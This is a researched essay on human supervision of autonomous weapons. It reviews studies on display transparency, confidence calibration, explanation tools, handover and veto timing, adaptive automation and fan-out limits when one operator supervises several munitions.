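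In another series of experiments, people accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, they had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. High transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but not enough to offset the effect of the shorter limit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much to see. Participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, mainly those they found difficult, but having the choice did not make them more accurate. A fixed high level of transparency did not improve accuracy either, although it made decisions faster. When the team pooled its work to date, high transparency did improve accuracy, and it also reduced workload and decision time. The paper also notes that fuller displays can make people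 more inclined to agree with the machine, which for a weapon would mean accepting more wrong targets along with the right ones.

Most of these tasks concern routes and vehicle assignments, and many of the participants were students, though a few studies tested professionals. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 ship's navigators understood an automatic collision-avoidance system better when its display was more transparent, and their workload was no higher. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has tested transparency together with handover on 24 Army aviators.

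### What the reviews conclude

The RoboLeader results alone show that performance did not always improve as machines became more transparent. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), the Army team's summary of its programme, therefore overstates the findings when it reports that performance "consistently" improved.

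Wider reviews are more cautious. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) examined 17 experiments and found a beneficial trend with a good deal of variation. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, found that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is the largest of these reviews, with 81 studies, and among the more favourable.

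The strongest dissent comes from a doctoral project at the University of Toronto, which found little evidence that transparency is a principle designers can apply everywhere. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found 46 eligible experiments and grouped them by how many kinds of information the fuller display added, so that similar experiments could be compared. The analysis converted the results to a common scale and averaged them, giving more precise studies more weight. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that in one such comparison, of ten experiments, the average did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance.

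Finding no average benefit in only ten experiments does not prove that there is none. The project had not yet pooled the results on trust, workload or awareness, or checked whether journals had favoured positive findings. Its results may also conflict with those of the other reviews because "transparency" can mean a battery icon, a sentence about fog or a probability, and there is no good reason to expect these to have the same effect. A designer of weapon displays would learn more from testing the particular display with its future operators, including on targets that the software gets wrong, than from any of the averages.

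### What a confidence score means

Usually nobody has established that the percentage beside a label is the probability that the label is correct, but most people will read it that way. If the screen shows "armoured vehicle, 87%", they will think there is an 87% chance that the object is an armoured vehicle.

The number comes from the classifier's last step. For each possible label *k*, the software computes a raw number *z*ₖ. Many classifiers then convert these numbers with a formula called softmax:

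score for label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …]

The formula doesn't ensure that the scores match how often the classifier is right, even though they are positive and add up to 100%, as probabilities do. Suppose there are two labels, "tank" and "other", and the raw number for "tank" is higher by 1.9. The tank score is then 87%. If engineers doubled all the raw numbers, every object would keep its label, so the classifier would make the same mistakes, but the tank score would rise to 98%.

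A score deserves to be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. For the label "tank", the condition is that, for every score *s*,

P(the object is a tank | its tank score is *s*) = *s*.

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 87% of the objects it gives a tank score of 87% really are tanks. Engineers check this by grouping test objects by score and counting the tanks in each group, and they can rescale the scores until they match the proportion of tanks in each group. A perfectly calibrated classifier may still be unable to tell one vehicle from another. This happens if 30% of the vehicles in a test are tanks and the classifier gives every vehicle a tank score of 30%.

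Calibration also depends on the test conditions. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were tanks and the scores were well calibrated. A score of 87% then means odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1, in favour of a tank. Near the village, only one vehicle in twenty is a tank, so the odds before using the camera image are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 6.7 by 1/19 gives odds of about 0.35 to 1, which is a probability of 26%. The screen still shows 87% because the tanks and tractors look the same as they did in the test.

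Vehicles may look different from those in the classifier's training images. Snow may cover their tracks, or they may be a type of farm machine that the images didn't include. Softmax still divides 100% among the existing labels and may assign nearly all of it to one, so an unfamiliar object can receive a high score. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images and display its warning beside the score, though this check can also fail.

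Deception is harder to guard against, because a good decoy looks familiar to the system. If an enemy places 30 decoys among 10 real tanks and all 40 objects are labelled "tank" with a score of 95%, the label is right only a quarter of the time. Camouflage can lower a real tank's score below the threshold, so that the tank disappears from the screen. Accuracy measured before the battle cannot establish how reliable the scores will be, because the enemy can later change what the camera sees.

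Even a well-calibrated confidence number is hard to use. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% stands for, and whether the screen should say "87% certainty" or "13% uncertainty". The wording affects decisions, and Chen and colleagues review research showing that people take more risks when a choice is presented as a possible loss than when the same choice is presented as a possible gain. People also misread extreme values. A rise from 95% to 99% increases the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, but it looks small.

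Chen and colleagues draw some general advice from this research, though they admit the literature is far from clear. They favour ranges and graphics over single numbers, and special training in reading them. They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success rather than failure. That may suit a route planner, but with a weapon it could focus the operator on the wrong question. An operator who sees "87% chance of destroying the target" doesn't learn what the object might be if it isn't a target, and attacking a harvester with a driver is a very different mistake from attacking a burnt-out tank.

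Showing uncertainty can still help. Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over from the system. For the munition, a plain statement that the software has never been tested in snow may be more useful than a percentage.

### Explanation dashboards

An operator cannot tell from a score why the system chose the label. Explainable AI, a field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, offers tools that show the reasons. Dashboards bring these tools together on a screen, and range from text boxes and pie charts to interactive displays in which users compare several algorithms.

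One popular tool is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). It changes parts of the input slightly, runs the classifier again and records how the output changes, then lists how much each feature contributed. In the munition's picture, it would cover one patch of the vehicle after another. If covering the tracks sharply lowers the tank score, the dashboard colours the tracks red.

Suppose the software labels a tracked harvester "tank", and the dashboard highlights the vehicle's tracks and bulk. The operator finds this sensible because tanks have both. The explanation may accurately describe how the software reached its label, but the label is still wrong. An operator who sees the explanation may check less carefully than one who sees only the word "tank". Puscas warns that explanations can persuade people in cases that need further verification and can reinforce a flawed mental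 model.

An explanation may also misdescribe the classifier. LIME examines only how the classifier behaves near a single input, and Puscas notes that it has sometimes been unreliable. The operator cannot easily notice such an error, because a neat heat map looks equally convincing whether or not it shows why the classifier chose the label.

Showing people a system's reasons does not necessarily improve their decisions. For the same doctoral project, Rajabiyazdi built a system that used machine learning to predict the condition of parts in a hydraulic machine. Twenty-four chemical engineering students estimated each part's condition using a graph of feature weights, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the software's rationale improved their performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on it. The students had technical training and were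 not in combat. Puscas considers many such tools understandable mainly to machine-learning experts, and some may add to an operator's workload in intense combat.

Explanations may be most useful after the mission. Puscas distinguishes explanation, which covers what a machine did, from display transparency, which shows what it is doing now. An operator with time to study why the munition misidentified a harvester last week may learn that it relies on tracks and bulk, and will then know what to watch for on the next flight. During an attack, a short list of features that don't fit the label, such as a missing turret, would probably help more than a detailed account of those that do.

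Puscas observes that if a weapon fully explained itself to its operator, responsibility for an error could fall entirely on her. That would be unfair if she had only eight seconds to read the explanation.

### Explanations in both directions

In the examples so far, information goes from the machine to the person. The 2018 review extended the SAT model so that people would also tell the machine their goals, reasons and expectations. The later squad robot already displayed what its software inferred the soldiers were doing, so they could notice when it was wrong. The next step was to let them correct it, for example by telling a planning program to ignore a constraint that no longer mattered.

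An operator's corrections to how a weapon classifies objects need limits. If the operator marks one object as a harvester, the weapon should cancel its attack on that object without changing the target profile that the commander approved.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model of two-way explanation and apply it to proportionality, the legal assessment that weighs expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage. Their example is an AI planning aid, not an autonomous weapon. The aid explains its reasoning to the planner with graphs of alternative outcomes and bounds on its confidence. The planner marks civilian sites that the attack might affect and specifies ethical constraints. Under the model, the aid's authority is adjusted as it and the planner learn from each other.

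The model tracks six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the aid's competence, their shared awareness, the person's trust, the aid's authority and the person's mental workload. Equations describe how each one changes. With the values in the example, the equation for authority is

rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

The imagined operation is a cyberattack that shuts down an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour so that aircraft can get through. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority rises at an initial rate of 0.18.

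In the simulation, expertise, competence and shared awareness grew for the first 30 minutes, and the balance of military advantage over civilian harm stayed slightly positive. Then trust collapsed, the aid lost its authority and the military advantage turned negative. The balance was positive for only 44% of the period, and the scenario's planners would have had to delay, abandon or redesign the attack.

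Maathuis and Cools tested the model only in this simulation, with no human planner and no AI system giving explanations. They set the quality of the aid's explanations, for instance, at 0.75. They take the result as a sign that the model works, because authority fell under uncertainty, as military doctrine would require. But uncertainty only weakly limits authority in their equation. With uncertainty at 0.35, authority starts to fall only when the other two terms together drop below 0.0875, for example when trust and shared awareness have both fallen to 0.1. The aid would therefore keep gaining authority until the planner had almost stopped trusting it.

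## How control passes between weapon and operator in action

A handover is a transfer of control between person and machine during a task. The operator above the village hands over control when she lets the munition search by itself, and she takes some of it back when she calls off a dive. Taking control back is usually harder than giving it up, because she has to work out what the munition has been doing before she can tell whether to stop it, and meanwhile it keeps flying.

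### Why people who monitor lose awareness

People who watch an automatic system are often slower to notice faults, and worse at handling them, than people who run the system by hand. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, blame designers who automate whatever they can and leave the operator mostly with two tasks that people do badly: watching displays and approving or rejecting the computer's actions.

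Lapses of attention are one reason. People get worse at spotting a rare event when they wait a long time for it, and they stop checking a machine that nearly always works. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1996 study in which people looked after a simulated engine while doing two other tasks. They detected 70% of the engine's malfunctions when they managed it by hand, but fewer than 40% when they monitored an automatic system. Among pilots the figure was below 60%. In another experiment by the same team, people caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Unreliable automation doesn't necessarily hold people's attention either, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability.

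Automation can also hide the signs of trouble. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific in the 1980s. One engine was gradually failing, and the autopilot compensated with the controls, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

A subtler problem is passive processing, where an operator who is only watching can follow every event on the screen without predicting anything. Steering requires the operator to predict what each movement of the controls will do, and a wrong prediction soon becomes apparent.

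Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied these causes using a navigation task automated by an expert system, an early kind of AI program. When the system failed, people took longer to decide what to do, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris judged passive processing the most likely cause. If they are right, a clearer screen or a louder alarm would solve only part of the problem.

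In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum". The more a system automates, and the more reliably it does so, the less likely its operator is to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Across 37 studies she analysed, people's ratings of their own awareness also matched objective tests of it very poorly. The operator above the village may therefore feel well informed and see no need to look again.

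### Controllers and monitors compared

In the late 1970s, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, compared people who controlled a system with people who monitored it. Their 18 students saw a target wander across a small screen. Some used a joystick to make a cursor follow the target, while others watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer made the cursor harder to steer by changing how it responded. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not noticed after six seconds, the computer gradually restored the normal response.

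The experiment lasted six days. One group steered for three days and then monitored, another monitored and then steered, and a control group monitored throughout. Those who steered from the start detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored (p < 0.01 for each measure).

Three days of steering also made people better at monitoring than newcomers, but three days of monitoring did not. Monitoring practice gave people no lasting advantage when they later steered. An operator who will supervise a munition may therefore benefit from learning to fly one by hand.

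Kessel and Wickens thought the feel of the joystick gave the steering group extra information. But according to Gawron, detection did not get worse when they later removed the stick's resistance. This makes the other part of their explanation more plausible, that people who steer form a better mental model of how the system responds.

Other experiments have found the opposite. In a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, which Gawron also reviews, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft when they could not see the ground. They took longer to detect a failure in a direction they were steering by hand than in one the autopilot controlled, and they missed failures only in directions they were steering by hand. Gawron notes that landing an aircraft is much more complex than following a target. William Rouse, an engineer, suggested in 1981 that steering helps people detect failures if it gives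 them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues.

By that reasoning, flying the munition by hand would help the operator notice a damaged wing but might make her less likely to notice the people on the road.

### How long a veto takes

A veto over an operator-supervised weapon is useful only if the operator can complete it in time. Suppose the munition's software picks a target 20 seconds before the last moment an abort would work. The operator cannot use all 20 seconds. The figures below are illustrative.

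| Step | Operator is watching | Operator looks elsewhere for 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches her screen | 2 s | 2 s |
| She notices the new target | 0 s | 6 s |
| She works out what is happening | 8 s | 8 s |
| She decides | 5 s | 5 s |
| Her command reaches the munition | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 17 s | 23 s |
| Result | 3 s to spare | 3 s too late |

Even an operator who is watching will sometimes veto too late, because the time people take varies. Suppose working out what is happening takes 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and deciding takes 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two times vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 seconds. If the sum also follows a bell curve, a margin of 3 seconds beyond the average would still leave about 20% of vetoes too late.

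Gawron reports a 1968 simulator study of pilots whose autopilot failed on the final approach. Without a warning light, they took about 7 seconds on average to notice that the autopilot was making the aircraft drift, and nearly 16 seconds to notice that it had stopped working. They missed 5 of the 216 drifts and 39 of the 216 cases in which it stopped working. The 24 pilots in a 1997 study responded to a sudden roll within 5 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator.

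These pilots were watching for mechanical faults, so their times don't transfer directly to weapons. But a munition that has chosen the wrong target may fly normally, which makes its error more like a silent failure than a sudden roll.

An alarm can help the operator notice a target sooner, but she still needs the 8 seconds to understand the situation, including whether the vehicle beside the barn is a tank. If she hurries, she may do the wrong thing. Some pilots in the 1968 study misidentified the failure, and some switched off the wrong part of the autopilot.

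Designers could give the operator more time by making the munition report its target earlier and circle before it dives. They could also make it break off unless she approves the target, as a semi-autonomous weapon would, although jamming could then stop the attack by blocking her approval. Crews defending against missiles, including the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, cannot delay the decision in this way because they have to act before the incoming missile arrives.

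### Adjusting the automation to the operator

Another approach is to divide the work so that the operator has enough to do to stay aware, but not so much that she falls behind. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer, ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. This involved monitoring the boxes, generating possible strategies, selecting one and carrying it out.

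The students dealt with the most boxes when they planned by themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated strategies together. The most boxes got through under fully manual control. These results give some support to a design in which the operator chooses the target and software does the steering, although the students never had to check that a target was what it appeared to be.

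A fixed division of tasks between operator and weapon may suit a quiet search but not one in which three vehicles appear within a minute. Adaptive automation changes the division during the task. The system estimates the operator's workload from signs such as heart rate, pupil size or the number of tasks under way. It takes over a task when the estimate is too high and returns one when it is too low. Bodily signals are noisy and differ from person to person, so the estimate may be wrong. Eye movements may help, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* found that disengagement and reduced vigilance affect a supervisor's gaze differently.

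Reducing an operator's workload does not necessarily improve her awareness of the situation. In Kaber's doctoral research, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people worked with automation that was on for anywhere from none to all of the time. The share of time it was on strongly affected their reported workload but had little effect on their situation awareness.

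A designer must also decide whether the system should ask before it takes over. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* reports an experiment in which people performed better during automated periods when the computer had suggested automation than when it had imposed it.

In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), pilots in a simulated French Rafale fighter had to destroy ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew without help, with an autopilot that they switched on themselves, or with an AI system that offered to take over altitude and heading. They missed 33% of their strikes without help, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI system. Their workload ratings fell in the same order, from 14.4 to 13.4 to 12.6 on a 20-point scale.

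This was a pilot study, and Paul and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor a test of statistical significance. They list the sessions in the same order each time, with the AI condition last. If the pilots flew them in that order, practice could account for some of the improvement. None of the conditions included an imposed takeover, so the experiment does not show that asking is better than imposing.

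### The Army aviator study

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, and also varied the display. Their participants were 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. Each sat at a desktop computer and did four jobs at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and managing fuel levels in two tanks.

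The program could take over any of these jobs. It estimated the aviator's workload from the jobs under way, without using bodily signals. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the program chose the job whose automation would reduce the workload most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, it chose a job to hand back to the aviator.

With forced handover, the program made the change and the aviator had no say. With voluntary handover, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a job or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. The opaque display had only the switches, while the transparent display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits. Each aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations, in an order that varied between aviators.

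Vogl and colleagues combined performance scores, questionnaires, eye tracking, heart recordings and questions asked during pauses into overall results for workload, situation awareness and trust. They report effect sizes as η² (eta squared), which here is roughly the share of the variation in scores, excluding stable differences between people, that a design feature explains.

| Feature | Workload | Situation awareness | Trust |
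|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent or opaque display | 0.35 (p = 0.002) | 0.29 (p = 0.005) | 0.11 (p = 0.098) |
| Voluntary or forced handover | 0.07 (p = 0.205) | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.34 (p = 0.002) |
| Interaction of the two | 0.29 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.012) | 0.10 (p = 0.131) |

They conclude that transparent displays raised workload, and that voluntary handover preserved comprehension and improved reliance. They also conclude that an opaque display with voluntary handover worked best, and they recommend this combination as the default for Army aviation. Explanations would be available on request or in training. The system would force a handover only in an emergency, and it would give the crew a clear reason and a quick way to take control back.

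The averages for individual measures support some of these conclusions better than others.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
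| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Aviators had clearly higher comprehension with voluntary handover than with forced handover, whichever display they used, and did much better at the radio task. Their perception scores were slightly lower. The higher comprehension was partly to be expected, because one question was about which jobs the program had recently automated, and aviators who had worked the switches themselves had an advantage in answering it.

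The case against transparent displays is much weaker. Aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays. The largest effect in the workload data was on multitasking efficiency (partial η² = 0.92). Vogl and colleagues describe it as worse with transparent displays, but their averages show it was better. They also report better projection with opaque displays, although the averages for projection were much higher with transparent ones. A reversed sign in the table or the analysis could explain the multitasking mismatch. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the study is a poor reason to remove information from an operator's screen.

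The finding about trust rests mainly on where the aviators looked. With voluntary handover, they spent less time watching jobs the program was doing, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated reliance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant only for the fuel task, and the trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. The program was set to score only about 80% on most jobs, so watching it may have been sensible. Its reliability stayed the same throughout, so the study could not test whether trust changed with reliability.

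Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, the sessions were short and a desktop task lacks the stress of a real mission. The main limitation for autonomous weapons is that the aviators worked on a multitask battery with no weapon in it. They did not have to identify a target or stop an attack, and mistakes only lost them points. The study gives a reason to ask operators before automating part of their work when there is time, but it does not show how quickly they could veto a strike.

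### When the drone completes the attack

Control can also pass to the machine at the end of an attack. Pilots steer many small armed drones by watching live video, and jamming often cuts the signal just before impact. Some newer drones can therefore follow a target the operator has locked onto and steer themselves for the final approach.

The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, describes this handover in a fictional case. A drone operator must stop armoured personnel carriers from reaching her battalion's position. She keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops, because both sides use similar vehicles and the software can't tell them apart. When she sees the carriers, the software starts tracking them, but the picture is poor and the vehicles are throwing up dust. A colleague has just lost his connection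 while attacking under manual control.

The operator switches on the autonomous mode, and the interface asks her to confirm the target. Her teammate, who is watching video from another aircraft, checks that no friendly forces are near, and the operator confirms the target. The weapon's video cuts out several hundred metres from the carrier. Soon after, her teammate tells her that the carrier is out of action.

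The Working Group describes the drone as fully autonomous, but under the US definitions it is semi-autonomous unless its software loses the carrier in the dust and picks another vehicle.

If the link fails when the drone is 400 metres from the carrier and flying at 100 km/h, the drone will arrive in about 14 seconds. The operator still knows which vehicle she confirmed, what the last picture showed and roughly when the drone should hit. She doesn't know whether it is still following the carrier, or whether jamming, distance or a technical fault broke the link. She also can't see if soldiers climb out with their hands raised or a civilian car pulls alongside.

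Her teammate's video may show all of this, but neither of them can abort the attack. They can warn friendly troops by radio, watch for the impact and hold back the next drone. The video also helps them find out what the drone hit, if they can tell one dusty vehicle from another.

She can therefore veto the attack only until she loses the link, and she may not know when that will be. In the story, she had never lost the signal so far from a target. It would be safer for operators to treat the confirmation as the final decision to attack, even if the video usually lasts longer. The Working Group recommends training operators in what the drone does when it loses its target, and showing them an estimate of its chance of tracking and hitting the target in the current conditions. A drone without the autonomous mode would probably have missed once the signal failed. The autonomous mode makes a hit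 more likely, but it also means that losing the link no longer stops a mistaken attack.

### Correct but unexpected behaviour

An operator with a working link and enough time may still not know whether to intervene. Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, met this problem while testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to work with crewed fighters. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) attributes the difficulty to machine behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Pilots learn to treat a surprise from conventional software as a fault, but trained software may surprise them because it has found a better solution.

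In a test in autumn 2025, the software had to keep an aircraft at a set height and speed inside an area on a map, and decide which way to turn at the edge. The aircraft made a turn that Search considered inappropriate, so he ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a collision.

Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software in any aircraft it flies. He offers principles for assessing the software rather than fixed rules for when to intervene.

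- Rate a task by how hard it is for the software. Software trained to patrol a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in an area of another shape.
- Use probabilities instead of intuition. Simulators can show how reliably the software performs each task, but operators must also ask whether the training conditions match those of the mission.
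- Count the operator's availability as part of the difficulty. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy aircraft may be able to send a command only once every five minutes.

That pilot could not usefully veto an event lasting 20 seconds, so the manual would have to set limits, before the mission starts, on what the software may do.

Search's second principle can be turned into a simple rule for intervening. Let *p* be the probability that the surprising behaviour is wrong, *H* the harm if the operator allows it and it is wrong, and *B* the benefit lost if she stops it and it was right. On average, stopping it is better when

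*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If intervening needlessly is as bad as failing to intervene when needed, the operator should intervene when the weapon's behaviour is more likely wrong than right. This rule might suit an odd choice of patrol route. If a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad as a missed target, she should intervene when the chance that the strike is wrong exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. She should therefore stop the attack even if she is 97% sure that the munition has chosen correctly.

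The hard part of the calculation is setting its inputs. A simulator gives a useful value of *p* only if it includes the kind of surprise the operator is facing, and the ratio of *H* to *B* is a moral and military judgement that the commander should make before launch. Search himself excludes choosing targets and firing weapons from the software's future role. The operator may be right to wait a few more seconds if an uncrewed jet takes an unexpected route and there is no risk of a collision. She should not wait if a munition turns unexpectedly towards the barn, because she can send it round again if she was wrong to stop it.

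## How one operator keeps track of many weapons

An operator with one munition over the village can watch it the whole time. With four, she can look closely at only one at a time, and what she knows about the other three gets older. If she gives each munition 15 seconds in turn, her picture of the first is 45 seconds old when she returns to it. In that time a person can walk 60 metres and a truck at 36 km/h can travel 450 metres.

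The operator's projection usually fails first. She may still be right that the second munition is searching the orchard, but wrong about what it will do next, because it has found something since she last looked. When she comes back to it, she has to work out which way its camera points and what has changed. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, attributes part of this difficulty to screens that split the information into camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. The operator has to combine these in her head and mentally rotate each view to match the map.

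### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. Each machine therefore needs the operator for IT seconds out of every NT + IT, and the number she can fit in is

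FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a munition can fly alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes the operator 15 seconds, the fan-out (the number of munitions one operator can handle) is 60/15 + 1 = 5. After she deals with one munition, the other four take her 60 seconds, which is exactly how long the first can fly alone.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. In other simulations, figures for aircraft have ranged from one to twelve.

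### Time lost to waiting

The estimate assumes that the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting (WT). A machine may wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. The corrected formula is

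FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, the fan-out falls from 5 to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated armed drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in the other. Waits due to lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 for queues. Typically, a participant who lost awareness forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

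Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier session, the waits reduced predicted capacity by 36% even for this version, and by up to 67% for the others. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing.

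Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that lost awareness caused most of the waiting is more persuasive, because it held in both the quieter session (63%) and the busier one (72%). An operator's spare time does little to shorten these waits, because she doesn't know that the munition needs her input.

### What the formula leaves out

An operator who runs as many machines as the formula allows is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With the figures above, each munition takes 15 seconds in every 75, or 20% of the operator's time. Three munitions would keep her busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so the 70% limit allows only three, even before counting any waiting time.

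Averages also hide simultaneous alarms. Suppose each of five munitions needs attention 20% of the time, at random and independently of the rest. The chance that at least two need it at a given moment is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%.

In practice the munitions are not independent, since several may report targets within seconds of each other if a column of vehicles comes out of a wood. In the earlier time budget for a veto, the operator needed 17 of the 20 seconds available, including 13 to understand the situation and decide. If two munitions pick targets at the same moment, she can't start assessing the second target until she has decided about the first, so her second veto arrives ten seconds too late.

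The formula counts all munitions equally, although one about to dive beside a group of villagers needs the operator's attention sooner than one circling an empty field. A late response can also allow an attack rather than delay it, because an operator-supervised weapon attacks unless the operator stops it. A display could sort the alarms by possible harm and time remaining, which would help as long as the software had detected the villagers.

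Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out. Perkins and colleagues predict that the overestimate will grow as the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate of it widens.

The older formulas can illustrate this with the same munition, which can actually fly alone for 60 seconds. If the operator trusts it to fly alone for only 30 seconds, she returns to it every 45 seconds instead of every 75, and the fan-out is 30/15 + 1 = 3. If she trusts it for 90 seconds, she returns 30 seconds too late each time, and the fan-out is 60/45 + 1, or about 2.3. Both mistakes reduce the number of weapons she can supervise, but the second also leaves a weapon unattended when it needs attention.

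### Commanding a group

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that giving one command to many robots reduces the operator's interaction time for each. If a 15-second command covers four munitions, the operator spends less than four seconds on each, and the calculated fan-out (the number of munitions one operator can control) rises from 5 to 17.

In three experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that group commands were necessary for controlling large numbers of machines but reduced the operator's ability to observe and direct each one. This is a serious loss when the machines are weapons. An operator can sensibly order a group of munitions to search the northern fields, but if one of them mistakes a harvester for a tank, she may need to stop it, and she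 first has to find out which one it is.

In field exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites, a single commander supervised a swarm of robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commander's workload. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. A few minutes of overload may be acceptable when the robots are searching buildings, but it is much too long if any of them may attack unless the commander intervenes within 20 seconds.

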